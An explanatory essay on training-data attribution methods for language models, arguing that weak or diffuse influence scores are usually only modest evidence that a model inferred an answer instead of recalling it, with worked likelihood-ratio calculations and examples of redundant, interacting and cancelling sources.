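# Whether weak or diffuse training-data attribution is evidence of novel inference

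## What attribution scores measure, and what weak and diffuse mean

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training data contributed to a particular output. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions of the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, the training corpus. The finished model holds no record of which document produced which adjustment, so the sources of an answer have to be inferred. Engineers use attribution to debug models and choose better data. Researchers who study reasoning use it to investigate whether a model reproduced an answer from its training data or worked it out.

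In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a Cohere model with 7 billion weights to calculate (7 − 4) × 7. The model subtracted, multiplied and gave 21. It could have come to that answer in at least three ways. One web page, perhaps an answer key, gave this exact sum with its result, or thousands of pages did, or none did and the model had learned subtraction and multiplication from other sums and applied them to this one. In the first two cases the reply is recall, an answer learned from one or more direct sources, meaning training documents that state the answer. In the third the model had only indirect evidence, meaning text that helps it reach the answer without stating it.

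Ruis and colleagues propose that reasoning which generalises should draw on a broad range of loosely related documents, each contributing a little to many different answers, whereas retrieval should rely heavily on a few specific ones. This is the intuition behind treating weak attribution as a sign of inference. It handles the case of the single answer key well enough, but the case of the thousands of pages is harder because each page may also contribute only a little. Whether attribution can distinguish the three histories depends on what its scores measure.

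### Removing one document

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as measuring the influence of each training entity on a model's behaviour. The entity is usually one document, but it can be anything from a single word to a whole dataset. The natural measure of a document's influence is the leave-one-out effect, which is how the model's answer changes when the model is retrained without that document. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats full retraining as the ground-truth definition of influence. It also separates influence from shared wording, since a document can closely resemble the answer without having affected the model.

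Exact counterfactuals of this kind require retraining, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes, so a corpus of 365 million passages would need 365 million training runs. Unlimited computing would not fix every problem. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leave-one-out effect is very sensitive to chance differences between training runs and tends to miss the combined effect of documents. If a thousand pages state the same sum, for example, a model trained without one of them can still learn it from the other 999.

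### The influence function

Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating how the trained weights would shift if one document counted for slightly more. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

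Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N documents, where the loss is the penalty for predicting a text badly. Give one document a little extra weight ε, and the quantity to minimise becomes

average loss(θ) + ε · loss(document, θ)

At the minimum the slope of this expression is zero, whatever the value of ε. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives H · dθ/dε + g = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g. One extra copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N. Multiplying the resulting shift in the weights by the effect of the weights on the answer's log-probability gives the influence score:

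score = (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The document gradient g lists how fast the loss on the document changes as each weight changes. The query gradient q does the same for the loss on the answer, given the question. The product is positive if a weight change that improves prediction of the document also improves prediction of the answer. The product also includes, between the two gradients, the inverse of the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves. The inverse shrinks directions in which the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place there and one more document barely moves them. One document can move the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Deleting a document corresponds to ε = −1/N, which gives an effect of the same size as ε = 1/N but with the opposite sign.

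For example, suppose a model's only weight is the average of 100 numbers, the average is 10, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from the weight. The Hessian is then 1. If we add the number 20, its gradient is −10, and the formula predicts that the average will rise by 10/100 = 0.1. The exact rise is 10/101, or about 0.099.

Scores for language models are measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A score of 1 means that an extra copy of the document is predicted to raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.72.

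The derivation assumes that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum. Language models rarely reach one, and their Hessian may have no inverse. In practice, researchers replace it with a better-behaved matrix and add a constant, the damping term, that keeps the weights near their trained values. Grosse and colleagues explain that the score then approximates the proximal Bregman response function rather than the leave-one-out effect. This function is roughly the result of fitting one document a little better while staying close to the finished model in both weights and outputs. They expect such a local measure to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a model solves (7 − 4) × 7 using a general skill at subtraction that arose through such a reorganisation, the scores may not identify the documents that produced that skill.

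### EK-FAC, TrackStar and BM25

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about 49 billion billion entries. According to Deng and colleagues, the compute needed to invert such a matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. Each candidate document also needs its own gradient. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking a full corpus for one question takes about as much compute as pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from general text, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents instead.

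EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the curvature matrix. It treats the network's layers as independent and, within each layer, replaces the large matrix with two small ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs do. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 256 trillion entries and the two factors 16 million each. The eigenvalue correction then remeasures the curvature along the main directions that the factors define. EK-FAC scores are still in nats. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the network's multilayer perceptrons, not to its attention layers. They checked the estimates against the proximal Bregman response function because retraining would have taken too much compute.

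Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues designed TrackStar to search a complete pretraining corpus without sampling (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). They trained a model with 8 billion weights on a corpus of 365 million passages. For each text, TrackStar computes the gradient and divides every component by its typical size during training. A random projection then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, a curvature correction reduces the influence of whatever is common to all the test questions, such as their template, and the vector is scaled to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them and ranges from −1 to 1.

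That last scaling step stops long documents with large gradients from filling the top of every ranking. In a simplified version of the method, leaving it out cut the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten from 39.3% to 1.5%. But the scaling also removes information about gradient size, which is needed to judge whether an influence is weak. A TrackStar score of 0.05 measures how closely two gradient directions align and cannot by itself be converted into a change in the probability of the answer.

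BM25 is a text-search method that ignores the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rarer words more weight. Two models trained on the same corpus would get the same BM25 ranking for the same query, even if only one of them had learned the answer. Researchers use BM25 as a baseline, and Chang and colleagues found it better than TrackStar at locating passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at locating passages that raise the probability of the answer when the model trains on them for one more step. They call only the first ability "attribution" and the second "influence", which differs from usage in the rest of the field and can make their results confusing to quote.

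Methods this different will sometimes disagree about the same answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that a single family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim.

### Four observations that people run together

A claim that an answer "has no source" can rest on any of four findings, none of which implies the others: the scores were small, the scores were scattered, a source failed to rank, or a search found no similar text.

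A signal is weak when every document's influence score is small relative to the information in the answer, measured as the negative log-probability the model assigns to that answer. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries 6.9 nats of information, so a document with a score of 0.07 accounts for about a hundredth of it. Ruis and colleagues divide every score by the information in the answer because the scores for a long worked solution and a two-word fact would otherwise not be comparable.

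A diffuse signal means that the total influence is spread over many documents, whatever its size. One way to measure this is to add up the positive scores and calculate the share held by the top k percent of documents. Grosse and colleagues call their own version of this measure very crude because it discards negative scores. If many documents push the answer up and down more or less at random, the positive half of that noise inflates the total and makes the influence look more scattered than it is. Another way is to fit a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A steeper line means more concentrated influence on a plot of score against rank, which Ruis and colleagues use, but less concentrated influence on Grosse and colleagues' plot of the share of documents above each score.

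The size and spread of attribution scores can vary independently, as the invented scores in the table show. Each answer carries 10 nats of information, and the corpus has 100 documents.

| Answer | Scores of the 100 documents, in nats | Total | Largest score as share of the information | Share of total held by the top 1% | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 5, the rest at 0.01 | 5.99 | 50% | 83% | strong, concentrated |
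| B | one at 0.05, the rest at 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.5% | 83% | weak, concentrated |
| C | all at 0.06 | 6.00 | 0.6% | 1% | weak, diffuse |
| D | all at 0.0006 | 0.06 | 0.006% | 1% | weak, diffuse |

Answers B and C have nearly the same largest score, so that number alone doesn't distinguish them. One document dominates B's scores, while C's are spread equally across the whole corpus and have a hundred times the total. If a single answer key had taught the model the sum, the scores would ideally look like A's. A hundred pages that each state the sum could produce C's scores, but so could a hundred pages of other arithmetic, and one would have to read the documents to tell which did. Size and concentration can also diverge in real scores. In the larger of their two models, Ruis and colleagues found that scores on reasoning questions were smaller than on factual ones but slightly more concentrated,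 though they allow that noise may explain the concentration.

A source is missing when an investigator knows that a document states the answer but the method has not ranked it near the top. For the prompt "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", Chang and colleagues show a typical direct source, a passage stating that the painter was born in Paris. TrackStar ranked a passage that states the fact in its top ten for 51.5% of some 5,400 facts, and BM25 did so for 84.5%. So for at least about a third of the facts, the corpus contained such a passage and TrackStar left it out of the top ten. This figure is approximate because an automatic classifier judged which passages state the fact, and it erred on roughly one in eight. Rank also depends on the number of candidates. When Chang and colleagues reran TRAK, an older gradient method, its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first true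 source always comes top, was 0.401 among 300 candidates per fact and 0.001 among 19.6 million.

Whether similar text is absent depends on the corpus, not on influence scores. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) checks whether exact runs of n consecutive tokens from a model's output appear in the corpus. The result depends heavily on n. Against a corpus made of the words "hello" and "world", only one of the five letters in "lloyd" is new, but both of its four-letter runs are. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure the distance from the model's output to the nearest passage in the corpus. A paraphrase can count as new under exact matching but not under this measure.

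### New to the corpus, to the labellers, or to everyone

Novel inference means reaching a correct answer that no source in the training data directly states. The definition requires correctness because a model can easily produce new nonsense. For that reason, Davydov and colleagues kept only correct or adequate outputs in their tests on specific tasks.

The definition doesn't specify how impressive the inference must be. The model that Chang and colleagues studied correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with Addis Ababa, and the passage that TrackStar ranked highest was a profile of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. They suggest that in such cases a model may be guessing from statistical links between names and nationalities. If no document in the corpus gives the place of death, the answer is a novel inference, though an unimpressive one. The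 definition also requires a decision about what counts as a "direct source". When one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21, Ruis and colleagues counted the pair as an answer to (7 − 4) × 7. But neither document states the answer to the whole question, so a model that combined them would have made some inference.

In the definition, "novel" means new relative to the training corpus. An answer may be in the corpus and still be new to the labellers, the people who wrote or graded example replies for the later stages of training, so their surprise is poor evidence about the corpus. For example, Ruis and colleagues asked what year the Beinecke Library opened. Few labellers would know offhand, but if even one page in the corpus gives the year, the answer counts as recall.

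Novelty relative to all human knowledge is a much stricter standard. A proof of an open conjecture would qualify, and it could have a direct source only if someone had already written it down unnoticed. Most novel inference doesn't meet this standard. For example, the product of two arbitrary twelve-digit numbers may not appear in any document, but anyone can calculate it by hand.

Most studies score only part of the training corpus. Ruis and colleagues scored 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text and left out the fine-tuning data, the examples later used to train the model to follow instructions. An answer with no direct source in that sample may still have one elsewhere in the training data.

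## When finding no source is evidence and when it is an argument from ignorance

The reasoning from a failed search to novel inference has three steps:

1. The model's answer is correct.
2. An attribution method found no document, or small group of documents, that accounts for the answer.
3. Therefore the model inferred the answer.

Failing to find a source for a correct answer doesn't show that the model inferred it. Suppose a model correctly names Lyon as the birthplace of a minor painter, and that it learned this from the only page in its training data that gives the birthplace. The attribution method ranks that page 40,000th, and the researcher reads only the first 500 documents. The researcher finds no source, even though the model recalled the answer. To conclude that the model inferred it, the researcher would also have to assume that the method would have found a direct source if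 the training data had contained one. The closer that assumption is to the truth, the stronger the evidence from a failed search.

### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers call an inference from missing evidence an argument from ignorance. The familiar examples are bad, such as the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But a doctor reasonably uses the same form of argument when judging a drug safe because large trials found no side effects.

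Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) covers both appropriate uses of the argument in everyday conversation and misuses, with the Salem witchcraft trials among its case studies. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), he accepts the argument in negative chemical tests and in historians' arguments from silence because their conclusions rest on positive knowledge as well as ignorance. That knowledge is a conditional about what would have happened if the thing in question had been present. For example, a chemist who adds silver nitrate to a water sample and sees no white precipitate can conclude that the water contains little or no chloride, because chloride would have produced one. The argument about attribution is missing a conditional of this kind.

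Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, considers Walton's elaborations of the argument from ignorance unnecessary and unhelpful. That disagreement is about the best general account of the argument, and we still need to know how a source would have shown up in the rankings.

*Arguing from Ignorance*, a textbook chapter on reasoning in medicine and public health, gives two conditions under which an argument from ignorance is reasonable. One is the closed world assumption, which treats a body of information as complete, so anything missing from it is false. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives the example of a timetable, which lists all the trains that run, so a passenger who finds no 3.10 train in it can conclude that there isn't one. The other condition is an extensive search. A passenger can't conclude much from reading only the first page of a complete timetable, or from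 reading every page of one that omits half the trains.

In attribution, the closed world assumption requires the candidates to include everything the model trained on. Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of 5 million documents, which doesn't meet this requirement. Chang and colleagues came closer by searching the complete pretraining corpus, but an extensive search also requires a method that ranks sources reliably, and TrackStar often didn't rank them reliably.

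### How far a failed search should move the odds

The chloride test hardly ever misses. Attribution methods miss often, so the useful question is how much support a failed search gives. Sober, a philosopher of science who examined the problem in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), defines strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. For a failed search the calculation is

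odds of inference after the search = odds before × P(no source found | inference) / P(no source found | recall)

Let d be the detection rate, the share of recalled answers for which the method ranks a direct source near the top. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of inferred answers for which the researcher still reports a source. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − f)/(1 − d). For a given detection rate, its highest value is 1/(1 − d), when f is zero.

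Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions in a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% in a 35-billion-parameter model. If we treat these figures as detection rates and assume that an inferred answer never shows a source, a failed search favours inference by a factor of at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, in the smaller model and 1/0.70, or about 1.4, in the larger.

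Suppose the smaller model gave 200 correct answers, of which it recalled 100 and inferred 100. The method finds a source for 55 of the recalled answers, but not for the other 45 or for any of the inferred ones. That leaves 145 answers without a source, of which 100, or 69%, are inferences. For the larger model, with the same split, the method misses 70 recalled answers, so inferences make up 100 of 170, or 59%. Someone who began at even odds should therefore be only modestly more inclined to believe that an answer without a source was inferred.

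The next table gives the result for other detection rates and other starting points, still with no false alarms.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of inference after a failed search, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 14% | 59% | 93% |
| 55% | 2.2 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 90% | 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |
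| 99% | 100 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

At detection rates of 30% and 55%, the starting probability matters far more than the search. A model that gives an obscure person's birthplace has almost certainly recalled or guessed it, and a model that correctly multiplies two arbitrary twelve-digit numbers has almost certainly calculated the answer. Most people would believe both before seeing any attribution scores, and a ratio of 2.2 shouldn't change their minds.

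In the row for a detection rate of zero, the method could not have found the source. Similarly, a fishing net with a wide mesh catches only large fish whether or not the lake contains small ones, so the catch is no evidence about small fish. Sober treats the fishing example as an observation selection effect, meaning that the way an observation is made limits what it can reveal.

A failed search is also weaker evidence than a successful one. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, points out that the probability of a hypothesis before an observation must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example with 200 answers, the probability of recall starts at 50%. It rises to 100% in the 55 cases where the search succeeds and falls to 31% in the 145 cases where it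 fails, so the weighted average is still 50%. If finding a source is evidence of recall, failing to find one must be evidence against it, but the shift can be small when failures are common.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer criticises what he calls the Probabilistic View, on which missing evidence counts when an investigator had strong reason to expect it. He argues that researchers in the sciences of the distant past rarely have strong reason to expect a particular trace, yet still draw on its absence. He defends the practice as a way of finding related assumptions to investigate. Researchers can reasonably use a weak attribution result in the same way, as a prompt to check whether the corpus was complete or whether the method can detect sources of that type. But this use gives them no reason to put more confidence in novel inference than the likelihood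 ratio supports.

### What the 55% and 30% figures assume

The argument starts from a correct answer, so the relevant detection rate is the one for correct answers. In their paper, Ruis and colleagues present the two figures as shares of the factual questions, and each model answered half of its 40 factual questions wrongly. They clarify in a blog post on the study that the figures cover only the correct answers, which means 11 of 20 questions for the smaller model and 6 of 20 for the larger.

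The search found the true answer much less often when the models answered wrongly, succeeding on only one of the 20 such questions for each model. Pooling all 40 questions would lower the rates to 30% and 17.5%, and the likelihood ratios to 1.4 and 1.2. The gap between correct and wrong answers is some evidence that the rankings reflect what the models learned, although models may also tend to fail on facts that few documents mention.

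Twenty questions is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's rate is about 34% to 74%, which gives a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3.9. For the larger model, the interval is about 15% to 52% and the ratio is between 1.2 and 2.1. The blog post also warns against comparing the two rates, because the models shared only 16 of the 40 questions and the larger model's questions were more obscure. The figures therefore don't show that the method works less well on large models.

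They are also not detection rates in the strict sense, because nobody had confirmed that each correct answer had a direct source among the 5 million sampled documents. Some searches may have failed because the source was in the corpus but outside the sample. For example, if the sample contained a source for 70% of the questions and the method ranked it in the top 500 for 79% of those, the overall rate would also be 55%. That rate is the right one to use for another failed search of the same sample, but it would be too low for an equally good method searching the whole corpus. Some correct answers may also have been guesses. If so, they had no source to find, and the true detection rate was higher than 55%.

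Applying the rates for facts to sums is harder to justify. Few web pages give the year the Beinecke Library opened, but a very large number may contain 7 − 4 = 3. A method that often finds the only page on a subject may rarely single out one page among thousands. If the detection rate for recalled sums were only 10%, a failed search would barely favour inference, by a ratio of 1.1.

The assumption of no false alarms matters less. A novel inference has no direct source to find, so false alarms can only come from misreading the documents or defining a source too broadly. For the smaller model, Ruis and colleagues reported finding the answer for 7.4% of the reasoning questions it got right, or 2 of 27, and in both cases the steps came from separate documents. If the model worked out both answers itself, the false-alarm rate is 7.4%, and the likelihood ratio drops only from 2.2 to 2.1.

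A model may work out 7 − 4 for itself even though a page in its training data states the result. The choice between recall and novel inference leaves out this possibility. Finding the page shows only that the model could have recalled the result, so a successful search is less conclusive in practice than in the calculation.

Running a second attribution method strengthens the evidence from a failed search only if the second method can find sources that the first one misses. If two methods each detect 55% of sources and their failures are independent, a second failed search raises the likelihood ratio in favour of inference from 2.2 to about 4.9. If both methods miss the same sources, perhaps because both perform poorly on facts that appear on thousands of pages, the ratio stays at 2.2.

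### Diffuse influence and inference

The calculation so far concerns a source that did not rank near the top. A diffuse signal is a different observation and needs its own likelihood ratio, because recall and inference can each produce both concentrated and diffuse influence.

| | Concentrated influence | Diffuse influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | The only page that gives a minor painter's birthplace | Thousands of pages that name Paris as the capital of France |
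| **Novel inference** | One textbook page with a rule that the model applies to a new case | Thousands of worked sums from which the model learned to multiply |

A model can recall a fact from thousands of copies, such as the capital of France, so diffuse influence doesn't by itself show that the model inferred its answer. The usual intuition that it does is based on only two of these four cases, recall from one page and inference from thousands of examples.

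Conversely, a novel inference can have attribution concentrated on one source. Suppose that only one textbook page defines an operation ★, by the rule a ★ b = a² − b, and that no document gives a value for 7 ★ 4. A model that answers 45 has made a novel inference, but it needed that page to do so. The page would probably dominate an accurate attribution ranking, even though the model learned squaring and subtraction from many other documents.

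Experiments have produced similar cases. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, describe language models that learn during fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then correctly answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in his city speak. The answer goes beyond the fine-tuning sentence, which doesn't mention a language, but it depends on that one sentence for the connection between John Doe and Tokyo. Ruis and colleagues found that eight documents with a method for calculating slopes appeared a total of 51 times in the larger model's top-100 lists for 20 slope questions. We can't infer those documents' share of the total influence from their places in the top 100, but a model can evidently rely on the same few documents when it applies a procedure to new numbers.

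The likelihood ratio for a diffuse signal is the share of inferred answers with diffuse influence divided by the share of recalled answers with diffuse influence. If the shares were 80% and 60%, a diffuse signal would favour inference by a ratio of only 1.3. If diffuse influence were more common among recalled answers, it would favour recall. This could happen if a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, as Ruis and colleagues suggest it may. That would also explain the slightly more concentrated reasoning scores in their larger model, if that difference is more than noise.

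### Conditions for an informative null result

A search that finds no source is informative only if the researcher knows how often the same method finds sources for comparable answers. Those answers should be of the same type as the answer in question, because the detection rate for capital cities is a poor guide to the rate for arithmetic. They should also appear about as often in the training data, and the model, corpus and cut-off rank should be the same.

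Strong conclusions also need a fairly large test. To support a likelihood ratio of 20, a method must miss no more than 5% of sources. Finding all of 20 planted sources doesn't establish a miss rate that low, because a method that misses 10% of sources would still find all 20 about 12% of the time. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes about 60 successes without a failure.

The search must also cover every stage of training. Suppose a company pretrains a model on web pages and then fine-tunes it on chemistry questions answered by first-year students, who are often wrong. The model correctly answers a question that every student got wrong. A researcher searches the fine-tuning data, doesn't find the right answer, and concludes that the model inferred it. But the answer may come from a chemistry page in the pretraining data, and fine-tuning may only have taught the model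 the format for answering questions.

In this case, failing to find a source is almost no evidence of inference, however good the method. The fine-tuning data contains only wrong answers to the question, so if the model recalled the right one, it must have done so from pretraining data, which the search doesn't cover. The detection rate for such a source is zero, and the likelihood ratio is 1. On other questions the students are sometimes right, so a failed search is stronger evidence. Suppose half of the recalled answers come from fine-tuning and the method finds 80% of the sources in the data it searches. The overall detection rate is then 40%, so a failed search favours inference by a ratio of 1.7, rather than the 5 it would be if all recalled answers came from fine-tuning.

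A search of only the pretraining data can also miss a source in the fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues left out the fine-tuning data, citing earlier research in which fine-tuning mainly enhanced abilities that a model already had. This is a fair reason to look for the origin of a general skill in pretraining. It is a weaker reason to rule out fine-tuning as the source of a particular worked sum, which a fine-tuning example could supply directly. The John Doe case depends on both stages, since the fact about where he lives comes from fine-tuning and the knowledge that people in Tokyo speak Japanese presumably comes from pretraining.

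Finally, the rival hypothesis must predict something different from what the researcher observed. "Recall" covers several rivals, and some of them predict a null result just as inference does. If a model recalls a sum from one page in the sample, the search should often find that page. The search may find no source if the model recalls the sum from thousands of pages, or from rare pages outside the sample, a possibility that Ruis and colleagues raise but consider unlikely. Suppose that 20% of recalled sums come from single pages, which the method finds 95% of the time, and 80% are heavily repeated, with sources the method finds 5% of the time. The overall detection rate is then 23%. A failed search nearly rules out a single page but barely counts against a repeated sum, so it favours inference over recall by a ratio of only 1.3.

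When a search finds no source, other observations can distinguish inference from the remaining explanations. A model that has memorised common sums should do badly at adding large, arbitrary numbers, whereas one that applies a procedure should do better. If the model recalls each sum separately, different sums should also usually depend on different training documents, but if it applies one procedure to all of them, the same documents should help with many sums.

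A more direct test is to remove or alter the documents that state the answer and train the model again. A recalled answer should then disappear, so one that survives suggests inference, but only if the researcher found nearly all of those documents. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a procedure for such experiments and tries it on factual questions, using text search and counts of terms that occur together to choose which documents to change. These existing methods did not fully explain the models' correct answers. Since a model can rarely deduce an isolated fact, the unexplained answers more likely came from documents the searches missed than from inference.

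## How a real source can leave a weak signal

A document that states an answer can have a tiny influence score even if the model learned the answer from it. Sometimes the score is tiny because removing the document really does have little effect, which retraining the model without each document in turn would also show. In other cases, the score is tiny only because influence functions estimate the result of retraining instead of measuring it, and a better method can correct only these cases.

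### Redundant copies

Suppose that k pages in the training data state an answer, and that a model trained on them gives the answer with probability

(k + 0.01) / (k + 1.01)

In the probability formula, the evidence for the right answer starts at 0.01 and increases by 1 with each page, while the evidence for all other answers stays at 1. The resulting probability exactly minimizes a loss with those weights, so the influence formula applies here without the approximations that language models require.

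| Copies in the data | Probability of the answer | Cost of removing one copy, in nats | Influence score of one copy | Sum of all single removals | Cost of removing every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.93 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 4.21 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 4.52 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Removing the only copy lowers the answer's log-probability by 3.93 nats, which divides its probability by about 51. With two copies, the effect of removing one is 93% smaller. With 100 copies, removing one lowers the log-probability by 0.0001 nats, and the 100 single removals sum to only 0.01, although removing all 100 lowers it by 4.61. If we delete the copies one after another, the first 99 deletions lower it by a total of 0.68 nats and the last by 3.93. Leave-one-out removal measures only what each copy adds after the model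 has already learned the answer from the other 99.

Dividing each score by the information in the answer, as Ruis and colleagues do, doesn't restore the signal. With 100 copies of the source, the answer carries only 0.01 nats, and each copy accounts for about 1% of that. With 1,000 copies, each accounts for about 0.1%. The signal is both weak and diffuse, even though the model is recalling the answer.

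A real language model won't follow this formula exactly, but its log-probabilities can't rise above zero either. If an answer's log-probability starts at −4.61 nats, 100 copies can add at most 0.046 nats each on average, and the last copy adds less than that average if each copy adds less than the one before. But if a model has to see a fact many times before it learns it at all, the copy that takes it over the threshold could add more than the copies before it.

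Redundancy affects both exact retraining and influence scores. In the example with 100 copies, the influence score of one copy is within about 1% of the true effect of removing it, so a more accurate method would still give a tiny number.

Adding up the influence scores of near-duplicates creates a separate error. The sum can be far too large as an estimate of the effect of adding the group, and far too small as an estimate of the effect of removing it. When the data contains one copy, its score is 0.49 nats. Multiplying by 99 predicts that 99 more copies would raise the answer's log-probability by 49 nats, but it can rise by at most 0.69, so the sum counts the same information many times. When the data contains 100 copies, their scores sum to 0.01 nats, but removing them all lowers the log-probability by 4.61.

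### Documents that interact

To correct the sum for overlap, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term to it. Let u be the sum of H⁻¹g over the documents in a group, which is N times the estimated shift in the weights when the group is removed. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example, with slope ∇f and curvature H_f. Their estimate of the effect of removing the group is

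change in f = (1/N) · ∇fᵀ u + (1/2N²) · uᵀ H_f u

The first term is the ordinary sum of influence scores. The second contains one product for every pair of documents, which is positive when the two documents affect f similarly. Doubling the size of a group of near-duplicates doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Adding the group instead of removing it changes the sign of the first term but not the second. The second term therefore increases the predicted harm from removing near-duplicates and reduces the predicted benefit from adding them.

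Heo and colleagues checked the estimates against retraining. They built groups of similar examples, trained models from scratch without each group, and measured the change in average test loss. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. The rank correlation between ordinary summed influence and the measured effects was strong on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the interaction term improved the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67.

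The researchers used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. With each method, they selected 13,534 examples from about 270,000. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered 19% correctly after fine-tuning on the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores, 47% after fine-tuning on random examples, and 53% after fine-tuning on examples chosen using the interaction term. This evidence about attribution is indirect, because they didn't retrain a language model without groups of documents, but it fits their explanation that the highest-scoring examples tend to repeat one another.

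The correction can't recover the full effect of a heavily repeated source. In the example with 100 copies, suppose the model's only weight is the log-odds of the answer. With the second term, removing every copy is estimated to increase the loss by 0.015 nats instead of 0.010, still far below the actual 4.61. The correction accounts for the curvature of the loss but keeps the first-order estimate of how far the weights move. By that estimate the log-odds fall by 1, but they actually fall by 9.2. An earlier correction by Basu and colleagues instead uses a series expansion for the movement of the weights, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable.

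Documents can also depend on each other. Suppose that a model can answer (7 − 4) × 7 only if it has read one page with 7 − 4 = 3 and another with 3 × 7 = 21, and that the pair adds 4 nats. Removing either page or both eliminates the 4-nat gain, so the effects of removing each page alone add up to 8 nats, twice the effect of removing both. This dependence makes each page look more important, so it doesn't explain a weak signal under exact retraining.

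### Contributions that cancel

A group of documents can also have a low total score because its members' scores cancel out. Suppose a website has 20 pages about a library. Ten give the correct opening year and raise the log-probability of the answer by 0.3 nats each, while the other 10 give a wrong year and lower it by the same amount. The website's total score is zero, and exact retraining without the website might also leave the answer almost unchanged. A researcher who scored whole websites to save compute would then miss 10 direct sources that they would have found by scoring each page separately.

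In *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), Choi, Heo and colleagues show that the standard group estimate, a sum of the members' estimated effects, amounts to replacing each effect with the group's average. This hides how much the members differ. The researchers measure that variation and divide each group into clusters whose contributions still add up to the original estimate.

One experiment with a small network trained on MNIST split each of 100 random groups of training images into two clusters and compared the clusters' effects on the ten digits. In one group examined closely, the clusters had opposite effects on several digits. Across all 100 groups, the median similarity between the two clusters' effects was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the effects were usually almost unrelated. For a typical test image, groups whose members' scores varied more tended to have larger errors in their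 group estimates.

Choi and colleagues then gave each cluster its own weight and compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than with retrained models. Weighting the clusters separately, instead of rescaling the whole group by a single factor, raised R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, from 0.891 to 0.945 on a logistic regression model and from 0.965 to 0.975 on ResNet-9. The ordinary sums already ranked the random groups well against the PBRF. The clustering is more useful for checking a total near zero, which can come from 20 irrelevant pages or from 20 influential ones whose effects cancel out.

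### Chance differences between training runs

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. These differences can hide a document's effect. Suppose the log-probability of an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. A loss of 3.93 nats would be obvious from one run with the document and one without. Measuring an effect of 0.05 nats with a standard error of 0.025 nats would take 800 runs of each kind. Measuring the 0.0001-nat effect of one copy among 100 with the same relative precision would take 200 million.

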